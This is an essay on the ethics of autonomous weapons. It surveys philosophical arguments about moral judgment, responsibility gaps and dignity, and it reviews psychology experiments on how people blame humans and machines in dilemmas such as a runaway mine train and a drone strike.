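Leveringhaus considers three objections to his argument about the loss of human choice. The first is that enemy combatants have no right to be spared. He answers that a permissible killing is still rarely desirable, and that pity and mercy are good motives for holding back. The second is that older weapons also separate people from their victims. He replies that a bomber pilot still decides whether to press the button, but accepts that his argument counts against any weapon whose operator has almost no chance to intervene. The third is that if autonomous weapons violate nobody's rights, saving enough lives could justify them. He grants this, but concludes that defenders of such weapons must meet a high standard because the weapons remove human choice.

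### When the robot at the checkpoint is right

Suppose that the person at the checkpoint really is an attacker. He ignores a third call and raises a rifle towards the hut, and the soldiers have no time to react. The robot fires and kills him. The shot is lawful, and a good soldier would have fired too. The positions described above would still lead to different assessments:

| Position | What is missing from the correct shot? |
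|---|---|
| Morality cannot be codified | Moral judgment, because the robot's program merely happened to suit this case |
| Acting for the right reasons | A reason of the robot's own, although the lives saved may matter more |
| Robillard | Nothing, if the people who posted the robot there had good reasons |
| Amanda Sharkey | Any understanding that the shot would end a life |
| Leveringhaus | A person who could have chosen to spare the attacker |
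| Malle and Scheutz | Nothing essential, if the robot weighed everyone's welfare and responds to correction |

If the attacker is about fifteen and seems to hesitate, a good soldier might risk shouting once more, even though the law allows him to fire. For Leveringhaus, the robot's shot in that case is a real loss, and a defender of the robot would have to show that such losses are rare or that the robot saves more lives elsewhere.

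If an inspector found that the robot had reacted to the attacker's limp, almost everyone in the dispute would have grounds to object. Malle and Scheutz could not defend the decision either, because the robot did not base it on anyone's welfare.

### What evidence could settle

Experiments could show whether learned systems judge well in situations nobody anticipated, and whether systems without feelings overlook things that people notice. Testers can change one feature of a scene at a time to find out whether the features that lead a weapon to select a person match its commanders' reasons. Researchers could also try to estimate how often soldiers spare people they could lawfully shoot.

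Experiments cannot show whether a killing requires a reason in the mind of whoever selects the victim. Leveringhaus traces this disagreement to two traditions, one that judges a killing by the killer's intentions and another that judges it by whether the target has become liable to attack, for example by posing an unjust threat. Someone in the second tradition can find nothing missing from the robot's shot at the attacker, and a more capable robot would not change either side's view. There is no agreed test for whether a machine could be conscious. The answer would affect premise 3 of the right-reasons argument but would not matter to someone who looks only at the target.

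How much a missing reason or a lost chance of mercy should count is also a moral question. But Leveringhaus, like Purves and colleagues, accepts that saving enough lives could outweigh these objections, so even people who share them need the casualty figures that armies have not published.

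## How people judge machines that take or risk lives

Philosophers disagree about whether anything is missing when a robot correctly shoots an attacker. Psychologists have studied what laypeople think, usually by giving them the same short story with either a human or a machine as the main character. Malle and Scheutz ran several of these experiments because their account of moral competence starts from what ordinary people expect of one another.

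### Four different questions

We can ask what the rubble robot should do before it moves, and, after it has dug towards the child, whether that was permissible, whether it was wrong, and how much blame the robot deserves. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Someone might think the robot should have gone to the older adult but that either direction was permissible. Someone else might think that leaving the adult was wrong but that the robot deserves no blame because it had no better option. Scheutz and Malle cite the philosopher Williston, who argued in 2006 that agents in moral dilemmas may act wrongly without being blameworthy.

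An experiment on only one of these questions can't answer the others, and people may judge humans and machines alike on one question but differently on another.

### The coal mine

In a story that Malle, Scheutz and three colleagues used in 2015, a repairman in a coal mine sees that a train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and steering. If it keeps going, it will hit a wall and kill them all. He can switch it to a side rail, which will save the four but kill a miner working there with a headset on. Some participants read about an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" instead of a repairman. Everyone then learned whether the repairman or robot had switched the train.

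In one experiment, 49 percent of participants called it morally wrong when a human switched the train, and 15 percent when he did nothing. The pattern reversed for a robot, with 13 percent calling it wrong to switch the train and 30 percent calling it wrong to do nothing. On a blame scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the human an average of 60 for switching and 12 for doing nothing, and the robot 40 and 29.

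Later papers describe the blame result inconsistently. Malle and Scheutz report in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* that people blamed robots more for inaction than for action. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues (2023) report in *Innocence over utilitarianism* that people blamed the robot equally for both. Scheutz and Malle's averages show more blame for action than for inaction, by 11 points for the robot and 48 for the human. People did blame the robot more than the human for inaction.

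Scheutz and Malle then changed the story so that the train slows down because it hits the miner. His death is now the means of saving the others, which the doctrine of double effect forbids. They expected far more of their 199 participants to call the switch wrong than in the earlier work, but the share rose only from 30 to 36 percent. The difference between human and robot disappeared. Participants blamed either agent more for acting than for not acting (41.6 points versus 21.5).

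Each participant then judged the other kind of agent in the same situation, and the order affected their judgments. When participants judged the human first, 14 percent condemned his inaction, but 35 percent did so when they had just judged a robot that did nothing. Scheutz and Malle suggest that thinking about a robot first made a man who did nothing look like a passive machine. Fewer people condemned the robot's decision to switch the train when they had already judged a human who did the same (24 percent, compared with 33 percent when they judged the robot first).

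Scheutz and Malle doubt that the difference disappeared because the miner's death was a means of saving the other four. The earlier story was slightly ambiguous, so participants might have seen the death as a means when a human switched the train and as a side effect when a robot did. The new story also stressed that the four miners "can be saved", which may have changed how people judged both the human and the robot.

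### Wording and appearance

*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* suggests another explanation. In the first of its three experiments, half the participants read that the agent decided to "switch the train onto the side rail", and the other half that it decided to "direct the train toward the single miner". People judged the human and the robot differently with the neutral wording, but not with the wording that mentioned the victim. The 199-person study used only the second wording, which may have removed the difference.

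The three experiments were designed mainly to test whether a robot's appearance matters. Participants saw drawings of a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot or a stationary AI system. The text about the two robots was identical. The table shows how many more points of blame each agent got for intervening than for doing nothing, so a negative number means people blamed inaction more.

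| Study | Human | Mechanical or undescribed robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 experiment | 48 | 11 |
| Experiment 1 (633 participants), neutral wording | 20 | −7 |
| Experiment 2 (941 participants) | 18 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 (423 participants), text only | 31 | 0 |
| Experiment 3, with a drawing | 18 | −5 |

The human's number is larger in every row, so people seem to blame a human more than a robot for intervening. Whether they blame robots more for not intervening is much less clear, because the robot's number is positive in two rows and close to zero in the others. Malle and Scheutz count Experiment 2, the largest, as a failure to replicate. The differences in Experiment 3 are also statistically weak. For the text-only version, the published p-value (the probability of a difference that large arising by chance) is 0.031, which matches a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test would give about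 0.06.

In Experiments 1 and 3, people blamed the humanoid robot in much the same pattern as the human, and only the mechanical robot differed. Malle and Scheutz conclude that a robot's looks affect moral judgment, perhaps because a mechanical robot seems more rational and less prone to guilt. The evidence for this is thin, since their direct comparison of the two robots in Experiment 1 was not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Sundvall and colleagues cite a 2021 study with a different pattern, in which people judged the decisions of robots with human-like faces more harshly than those of either humans or plainer robots.

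These experiments also measured trust, with questions such as how far people would rely on the agent in a dangerous task. In Experiment 1, people gave higher ratings to agents that had intervened, even to the human, whom they also blamed more for intervening. People can therefore blame someone for a decision and still prefer to work with a person who is willing to make it. In every experiment that reported these ratings, the human scored higher than the machines, whatever he did.

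### The drone strike

Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, in *AI in the Sky*, moved the dilemma to war, using the plot of the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists preparing a suicide bombing, but a child has entered the area the missile would hit. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system must launch or cancel the strike.

Two of the three studies asked participants what the agent should do before telling them what it did. About 83 percent thought the pilot should launch, compared with 83 percent for the AI and 80 percent for the drone. People seemed to apply the same norm to all three.

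Participants still blamed the pilot and the machines differently. They generally blamed cancelling more than launching, since most of them wanted the strike. After adjusting for this general preference in Study 1 (720 participants), Malle and colleagues found that the pilot got 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, while the machines got 7.2 points less. They found the same pattern for the AI in Study 2 (549 participants), with a difference of 9.6 points in each direction.

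Malle and colleagues think the chain of command explains why people judge the pilot and the machine differently. A pilot who launches can justify himself by pointing to his commanders' approval, and a pilot who cancels has gone against them. People may see a machine as outside that hierarchy, so they excuse it less for launching and blame it less for cancelling.

Malle and colleagues tested this in two ways in Study 3, with 556 participants. When they removed the word "autonomous" from all but the first mention of the drone, the difference between drone and pilot was no longer significant. In another version, the commanders gave the pilot full authority to decide. An ordinary pilot got over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, but a pilot with this authority got only 8.5 points more. Both results fit the explanation, but the effect of giving the pilot authority narrowly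 missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the lack of a significant difference between drone and pilot doesn't prove that people judged them alike.

If the explanation is right, the same justification will reduce blame more for some agents than for others. "My commander approved it" would help a soldier at the checkpoint more than a robot. But people would also blame the robot less than the soldier for holding fire against orders, which is useful to know when designing robots that can refuse them.

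Many participants refused to treat the machine as a moral agent, writing that it was "merely programmed" or lacked a moral compass. In Study 1, 29 percent of those who read about the AI and 51 percent of those who read about the drone responded this way. Malle and colleagues left these participants out of the analysis. They argue that excluding them doesn't affect the comparison between launching and cancelling, because most of them gave the machine little or no blame for either.

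The exclusions still weaken the comparison between human and machine. People who thought it absurd to blame a drone stayed in the study if they were randomly assigned the story about the pilot, but were excluded if they were assigned the one about the drone. The two groups therefore differed in more than the story they read, and people who accept machines as moral agents may also have different views about missile strikes. The drone results describe only about half of those who read that story. In the coal-mine experiments, between 23 and 36 percent rejected machines as targets of blame. Malle and Scheutz analyzed the results with and without them, which is more informative.

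### Innocence and numbers in a rescue

The coal-mine story contrasts acting with doing nothing, so it can't separate a preference for saving more people from a dislike of robots that stand idle. Sundvall and colleagues wrote a dilemma in which the agent always acts. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat, and all three fall into the sea. A human or robot lifeguard only has time to save either the fisherman or the two who caused the accident.

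Their seven experiments had 3,752 participants in total. In the first, people approved of the robot's decision about one point more on a seven-point scale when it saved the fisherman. For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.3 points and not statistically significant. An accompanying web survey by Yle, the Finnish public broadcaster, drew about 19,000 responses about the robot. Saving the fisherman scored 6.32 out of 7, and saving the drunk pair 2.94. When the crash was a pure accident, the scores were nearly equal, at 4.93 for the fisherman and 5.10 for the pair. The survey had no human lifeguard for comparison, and anyone visiting the website could answer.

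Later experiments varied who was to blame. People judged the robot most harshly when it saved one drunk fisherman and left two innocent people to drown. British and other English-speaking participants rated this decision 0.69 points less acceptable for a robot than for a human, and Czech participants rated it 0.76 points less acceptable. When everyone was equally innocent or equally guilty, people judged the robot more harshly than the human for saving one person instead of two, but not for saving two.

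Sundvall and colleagues conclude that people hold robots more strictly to whichever norm stands out most in the situation. People judge a robot's bad decision more harshly than a human's, but they judge good decisions about the same. This may not apply to every dilemma, since the researchers found no significant difference between human and robot in one experiment with a single guilty boater and a single innocent fisherman. The difference is also small compared with the effect of the decision. English-speaking participants rated saving the guilty 2.3 points less acceptable than saving the innocent, more than three times the largest gap between robot and human.

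### Whether a machine should decide at all

All these studies take it for granted that the machine makes the decision. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, asked whether it should. In most of their nine studies, participants in the United States and Canada rated how permissible it was for a human or a machine to decide, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Decision | Human | Machine |
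|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| The same surgery, and the child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |

A good outcome made people more willing to accept the machine but did not remove the gap. Ratings for the story about the failed drone strike hardly changed when Bigman and Gray took out wording that might have turned people against the machine. They removed the description of it as "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and the matching praise of the human officer.

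These results are compatible with the drone studies, where about four in five participants thought that the machine should launch, because participants in the two sets of studies answered different questions. A person can believe that nobody should have left the decision to a machine and still believe that the machine, once it has to decide, should choose what a human ought to choose.

People rated the machines as much less able to think than the humans, and as almost unable to feel. These ratings statistically accounted for part of the aversion. But when Bigman and Gray gave a medical computer an expressive voice and had it claim to feel emotions, people did not find it significantly more acceptable. People were more accepting of a machine that only gave advice. When 100 people chose who should decide about the surgery, 64 chose a doctor with the computer's recommendation, 32 chose the doctor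 alone and 4 chose the computer.

Greater accuracy increased support for the computer only when people chose directly between it and the doctor. Seven percent of participants chose the computer when both succeeded 75 percent of the time, and 72 percent chose it when its success rate was 95 percent. Other participants each rated only one decision-maker, after reading that doctors succeed 75 percent of the time on average. The computer's higher success rate made no significant difference to their ratings, which were 2.94 for the average doctor and 2.63 for the expert computer.

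### Harm and intention

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, looked for the reason in how people weigh harm and intention. They gave participants nine stories about mishaps and misconduct by "Alice", who was either a human or a machine. After excluding careless answers, they had 625 participants, who rated how harmful, how intentional and how wrong each action was. Zhang and colleagues then fitted a formula to the ratings. With wrongness W, harm H and intention I each running from 0 to 1, the results were:

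H: W = 0.161 + 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI

Machine: W = 0.199 + 0.334H + 0.216I + 0.158HI

Suppose a guard at the checkpoint shoots the farmer by accident (harm 1, intention 0). The formula gives a wrongness of 0.37 if the guard is human and 0.53 if it is a robot. If the guard instead tries to kill the farmer and misses (harm 0, intention 1), the wrongness is 0.53 for a human and 0.42 for a robot. People thus judge a robot more harshly than a human for an accidental shooting, but less harshly for a failed attempt to kill. None of the nine stories involved killing in war, so these numbers only illustrate the formula.

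The difference in how much weight people give to harm shrinks as actions become more deliberate. In a version of the analysis that allows for some participants being stricter than others, the difference disappears for the most deliberate actions.

Zhang and colleagues also varied how they described the machine. People judged it more as they would a human when they thought it could plan and act, but not when they thought it could feel. This is consistent with the failure of Bigman and Gray's expressive computer. Giving a military robot an anguished voice would probably do little to make people judge it as they judge soldiers.

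### What short stories can show

These experiments allow a fair comparison that nobody could arrange with real deaths. Participants are randomly assigned to read about a human or a machine, and the events are otherwise identical, so a difference in judgment must come from what people think about the agent.

However, the stories remove most of what makes real decisions hard. Participants know that the train will kill four miners if nobody acts, but a soldier or robot at the checkpoint doesn't know who the person is. People who later hear that he was a farmer may find it hard to judge the shot by what the guard could have known. Participants in the drone studies spent a few minutes on the task, were paid about 35 cents in Study 1, and had no relatives at risk. Their answers are evidence of how onlookers judge, and bereaved families or soldiers who work beside such machines might judge quite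 differently.

Participants also had to imagine the machine, and most of the experiments took place before the public had much experience of driverless taxis or conversational AI. Malle and Scheutz expected judgments to change as robots became familiar. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how people would react to a shooting by a robot today.

The sensitivity to wording weakens the experiments, but it may also matter in real incidents. A reporter can write that a car "changed lanes" or that it "steered into a cyclist", and both may be accurate. If a phrase can remove the difference in how people judge humans and robots in an experiment, the wording of the first reports of a real death could similarly affect how people blame the machine. Researchers could test this by taking records of actual crashes and changing only the wording and whether a person or a computer was driving. They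 could also interview people hurt in comparable crashes, some with human drivers and some with computers, to see whether they judge the same way as participants in the experiments.

### Why approval does not make an act permissible

Even if better studies found that most people accept a certain use of armed robots, that would not show that the use is permissible. In the drone studies, large majorities thought the agent should fire despite the risk to the child. But whether the strike is proportionate depends on how likely the bombing is, how many people it would kill and how likely the missile is to kill the child, and a survey can't settle any of these. Bigman and Gray's story was set in Baghdad, but the people who judged it lived in North America, so residents of the suburb that the missile hit had no say.

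Popular judgments can also conflict with well-established rules. Suppose the older adult under the rubble caused the collapse by knocking out a supporting wall. Sundvall and colleagues' results suggest that many people would then want the robot to leave him and save the child. But the robot can't properly judge his guilt in the minutes it has, and rescuers do not usually rank victims by guilt. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons can determine which of the wounded are treated first, even if one of them started the fight.

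Disapproval is also weak evidence that letting a computer decide would be wrong, because it depends so much on how the question is asked. The participants who rated Bigman and Gray's expert computer on its own knew that it succeeded more often than the average doctor, but this did not make them significantly more willing to let it decide. When people had to choose between a doctor and a computer with that success rate, most chose the computer.

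Even so, a rescue service or an army has reason to take disapproval seriously. Someone who fears robots and is trapped under a building may stay silent when one approaches, which makes them harder to find. People also have a fair claim to a say in which machines may decide whether they live. For the checkpoint robot, that means asking the farmers who walk home along the road, whom none of these studies surveyed.

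## Who answers for the harm, and whether machine killing offends dignity

A farmer who walks home past the checkpoint could believe that the robot makes fewer mistakes than soldiers and still object to it. If it killed someone by mistake, perhaps nobody could fairly be held responsible for the death. He might also feel that being killed by a machine is degrading in a way that being killed by a soldier is not.

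### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

The best-known argument that autonomous weapons would leave nobody responsible comes from Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom to try here. His argument runs as follows:

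1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can normally answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for what an autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The commander who sent it cannot fairly answer for that either.
4. Nor can the weapon itself.
5. Therefore, armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow supports premise 1 by appealing to respect for the enemy. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing people, he says, we treat them "like vermin". Their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. Another reason is practical: courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify anyone responsible.

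Sparrow thinks programmers escape blame if they warned the army about the weapon's limits, or if the weapon learns from experience and makes choices they could neither predict nor control, much as parents do not answer for what their children do after leaving home. A commander who fires artillery answers for shells that go astray. But Sparrow thinks an autonomous weapon differs from inaccurate artillery because it chooses its own targets, and the commander's orders influence that choice but don't determine it. The machine cannot answer for the deaths because nobody can punish it.

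He was writing about unusually capable machines that had something like beliefs and desires and could revise them. He accepted that the weapons of 2007 raised no special problem of responsibility. A checkpoint robot that combines an image classifier with a few fixed rules is arguably closer to those weapons than to the aircraft in his story, although a classifier can also behave in ways its makers did not expect.

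### Whether every wrongful death needs a culprit

Simpson and Müller (2015) mainly dispute premise 1 in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. They compare weapons with bridges. Public authorities decide how reliable a bridge must be, an engineer builds it to that standard, and drivers keep to the weight limit. If a seven-ton truck breaks a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is responsible. If the bridge breaks because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it strong enough could have done more good elsewhere.

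Simpson and Müller would treat armed robots in the same way. Regulators would set a reliability standard, engineers would meet it, and commanders would use the robots only in the conditions it covered. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the deaths that resulted. If everyone did their part, nobody would be to blame for the mistakes the standard allowed, such as one noncombatant attacked for every 100 combatants.

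People who use a bridge accept a small risk and get something in return, but villagers near a battlefield never agreed to the robots. Simpson and Müller answer that human soldiers already put the villagers in danger. They therefore require that robots expose noncombatants to less risk than an all-human army would, and that this risk be as low as technology allows. They use an example adapted from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death:

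| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe to protect the rest. Policy G also spreads risk unequally, but it makes everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller think armed robots could be like G, keeping the soldiers out of danger and leaving the villagers in less danger than they would otherwise face.

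This is a good answer if every villager's risk falls, but the average risk can fall while some people's rises. If the robots often mistook crutches for rifles, villagers who walk with crutches would be in the position of the unlucky million in policy F. Regulators would have to measure the risk to such groups separately. They would also need reliable figures for how often soldiers kill noncombatants by mistake, which are hard to get. The requirement to make the risk as low as technology allows may be stricter than Simpson and Müller suggest, because it seems to rule out a robot acting alone if a soldier who approves each shot with the robot's help makes fewer mistakes.

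In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) agree that some deaths will leave nobody to blame, but object that a standard based on technical feasibility gives engineers too much power to decide which ones. Experts may honestly conclude that nobody was at fault when a well-informed public would disagree. For much the same reason, courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence.

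### The commander who sends the robot

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers. Children make real decisions, so their commanders don't fully control them, but the children don't understand enough to be blamed. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. Giving a weapon to someone who isn't competent to use it is at least negligent, like letting a learner driver take a car out alone.

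The same reasoning applies to a commander who knows that a robot is unpredictable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that a commander with enough knowledge and training can fairly be blamed for consciously deploying such a system if it then unlawfully kills civilians. The philosopher Himmelreich also explains a commander's responsibility in terms of control. Not knowing the exact target is a poor excuse if the commander knew beforehand that this would be the case. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* that users of these weapons will probably not know who or what they will hit.

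Sparrow could accept this and say that it covers only part of the wrong. The commander of his imaginary aircraft may be guilty of recklessness, but he did not decide to bomb people who were surrendering. If the aircraft made no genuine choice, however, there is no further decision to answer for, and if it did make one, it is unclear why the aircraft should not be responsible. Robillard, in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, accuses Sparrow of the same incoherence he finds in Purves and colleagues. The child soldiers are Sparrow's best defense, since they seem to choose without being fully responsible, but a classifier that mislabels a shovel does not choose even in that limited sense.

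Holding a commander legally responsible for harm done by a robot is harder than the moral argument might suggest. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires that a subordinate committed a crime, and a robot cannot commit one. Prosecutors could instead charge the commander over the decision to use the weapon. But the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so carelessness would rarely be enough for a conviction. National military law can punish negligence, but only if the army is willing to prosecute.

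### The operator who takes the blame

Sparrow worries that nobody will be responsible, but the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish is concerned that the wrong person will be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, protecting the machine's reputation.

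One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the tank. Other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline blamed the accident primarily on "human error". The plant's managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

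Another is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots in control, and one of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot began to correct the angle, the warning started again. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor.

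Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software had misclassified her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Soon after the crash, the local police chief said Uber would "likely not be at fault" and declined to rule out charges against the safety driver.

The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots did make serious mistakes, and the Uber driver may have been looking down. A few selected accidents also cannot show how often blame falls on the wrong person. Elish offers the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s but whose technicians largely escaped blame. When the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Operators therefore seem most exposed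 to blame just after a sudden, public accident, before anyone has examined the machine.

Even if Sparrow is right that nobody deserves the blame, people may still blame someone, so his worry and Elish's can both come true in the same case. Participants in experiments also put some blame on the robot, though it can't be fired or imprisoned.

### Punishing the robot, or finding a volunteer

Sparrow considers ways an army might punish an intelligent robot, such as docking its wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. He argues that none of these is punishment unless the robot suffers in a way that people can take seriously. A grieving relative would not be satisfied to hear that the robot's gears needed oil or that it could no longer play chess online. A robot that could really suffer would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of soldiers would still put a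 person at risk.

An essay in The Gradient calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and looks for reasons to punish robots that can respond to blame. If the purpose of punishment is to prevent further harm, correcting a robot may work better than imprisoning a person, because engineers can correct every copy at once. But then it's hard to see how punishment would differ from repair. If the purpose is to condemn a wrongdoer, punishment requires someone who can understand the condemnation.

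Punishing robots could also help people avoid blame. An army could announce that it had destroyed the machine that did the killing, and nobody might ask who had deployed it on a farm road. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have a similar concern about proposals to make machines legal persons, which the European Parliament considered in 2017. Such schemes might help victims get compensation, but they could draw attention away from the people who should have prevented the harm.

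Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the robots do. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It would be fairer than blaming an officer who never agreed to take responsibility. It might also satisfy Sparrow's first premise, which requires only that someone "accept responsibility, or be capable of being held responsible".

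A general who signed the blank check could promise to explain each death, apologise, resign or accept a penalty, but the promise would not make him guilty of a mistake he had no part in. This matters if responsibility means deserving the family's resentment, because a volunteer who did nothing wrong doesn't deserve it. It matters less if responsibility mainly means explaining a death and making amends, since a volunteer can do most of that. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the debate to an older disagreement about the importance of reactive attitudes, which are feelings such as resentment and gratitude.

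### Who answers for the farmer

Suppose the checkpoint robot takes a farmer's shovel for a rifle. It orders him to stop twice, but he is deaf and keeps walking. The robot wakes a soldier in the hut and gives him five seconds to veto the shot. He does nothing, and the robot kills the farmer. An inquiry then establishes these facts:

| Who | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
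| Designer | The robot had hardly been tested at dusk, and the manual said so | Run more tests, or prevent the robot from firing in poor light |
| Commander | He had read the manual and knew that farmers used the road every evening | Put soldiers on guard at dusk, or require their approval for every shot |
| Soldier | He saw a blurred figure on a screen, labelled "armed" | Press the veto button, with no time to check the label |
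| State | Its reviewers had seen only the results of daylight tests | Demand tests at dusk before approving the robot |

The commander deserves most of the blame, because he knew about the danger and could easily have avoided it. The designer deserves some too. Sparrow says a warning passes responsibility to whoever deploys the weapon, but that seems too generous to a designer who knew the army would post the robot on roads at night. The soldier had the least chance to prevent the death, yet he is probably the one the first news reports would mention. If his superiors then say a human was supervising the robot, he becomes what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

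Riesen claims that autonomous weapons would spare soldiers moral guilt. On the Blog of the APA, he bases this partly on Simpson and Müller's view that responsibility for mistakes would fall on different people in different cases, such as the operator or a defense contractor. At this checkpoint, the soldier would be relieved of guilt only if investigators considered more than the soldier's power to veto.

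Now suppose that everyone had been careful. The designer had tested the robot thoroughly at dusk, the state had checked the results, and the commander had used it as instructed. The robot fired because of a rare combination of posture and reflected light that nobody had reason to expect. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's four kinds of responsibility help to show what is missing in this version:

- **Culpability** means deserving blame because of what one intended, knew or controlled. Nobody is culpable for the farmer's death, so this gap remains.
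- **Moral accountability** is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. The commander can tell the family why he put the robot there. But if nobody can interpret the classifier, he can't tell them why it took the shovel for a rifle.
- **Public accountability** is the duty of officials to explain their actions to a public forum, such as a parliament or court. The state can do this unless it keeps the records secret or lets a contractor withhold them.
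- **Active responsibility** is the duty to prevent harm in the first place. Everyone fulfilled it before this death, and they now have to make sure that it does not happen again.

The gap in culpability is therefore narrow, and it may not last. Once the army knows about the reflection, a commander who leaves the robots in place without correcting them can no longer say that the next death was unforeseeable. The other gaps depend on choices that can be changed, such as whether to keep usable records. They can also arise without autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that large bureaucracies already divide decisions among so many people that it is hard to blame anyone.

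They also give a military example of a gap in active responsibility. Soldiers may know that they must use a weapon lawfully but still use it unlawfully because they lack training or cannot resist pressure from superiors. This could have happened in the first version of the checkpoint case if the commander had been afraid to leave an expensive new robot switched off.

Under international law, a state answers for violations by its armed forces even if no guilty individual is found, and it may have to pay compensation. But a lawful mistake may not count as a violation, and then the farmer's family could depend on voluntary payments. Requiring the state to pay whenever its robot kills a civilian by mistake would help the family and give the army a reason to prevent such deaths, though perhaps a weak one if the payments were small.

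### The dignity argument

Some critics would still object if a responsible person stood behind every shot. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, and the philosopher Peter Asaro were among the first to argue that killing by machine offends human dignity. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* shows that campaigners still include dignity among their concerns. The argument can be put in four steps:

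1. Every person has a worth that others must take seriously, even when they may lawfully kill that person.
2. To take it seriously, whoever decides on the killing must grasp what it means to end a life.
3. A machine cannot grasp this.
4. Letting a machine make the decision therefore wrongs the person it kills, even if that person is a lawful target.

The dignity argument resembles the objection that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, but it is about what the victim is owed, so the wrong is done to the person who dies.

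Premise 2 is hard to reconcile with artillery. A gun crew may know nothing about the people its shells will kill. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim individually, most artillery fire violates it. If it only requires a person to decide to attack a particular position, a commander who sends a robot against that position seems to meet the requirement. Defenders can reply that the crew at least chooses a place and a time, while the user of an autonomous weapon may not know whether it will attack anyone. The difference is real, but it shrinks as the army limits where the weapon can go and how long it can operate.

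Landmines fit the argument better, because a mine understands nothing and kills whoever steps on it. In 2007 Sparrow suggested that part of what is wrong with mines is that nobody takes responsibility for who gets killed. Most countries have banned mines designed to kill people, mainly because these mines maim civilians, often long after a war has ended. A robot that reliably spared civilians would not have that fault, so the ban does not show that governments accept the dignity argument.

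A cruel soldier might understand exactly what his victim's life is worth and enjoy destroying it. Being killed by him seems more degrading than being killed by a machine, so understanding the value of a life is not enough to respect it. Defenders of the dignity objection can reply that such understanding is still necessary and that the cruel soldier offends dignity in another way. They can add that an army could condemn him for breaking its rules, whereas an army that deploys a killing machine has adopted indifference as its policy. This reply is persuasive against an army that deploys robots carelessly, but weaker if people chose the robots because they would kill fewer innocent people, since that choice shows concern for human life.

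### Respect as a convention

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, accepts that the argument's foundations are weaker than some critics have claimed. Its strongest form requires that the robot itself do the killing. If the robot is only a means by which people kill, whether killing with it shows disrespect depends largely on convention. He still thinks this is enough to justify a prohibition, because conventions can have moral force, as when people agree that spitting on a corpse insults the dead.

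This also affects his argument about responsibility. If the robot is only a means, the people who use it are the killers and can answer for the deaths. The responsibility gap and the offense to dignity both look more serious if the robot itself is the killer, so an opponent of autonomous weapons weakens both arguments by insisting that machines are merely tools.

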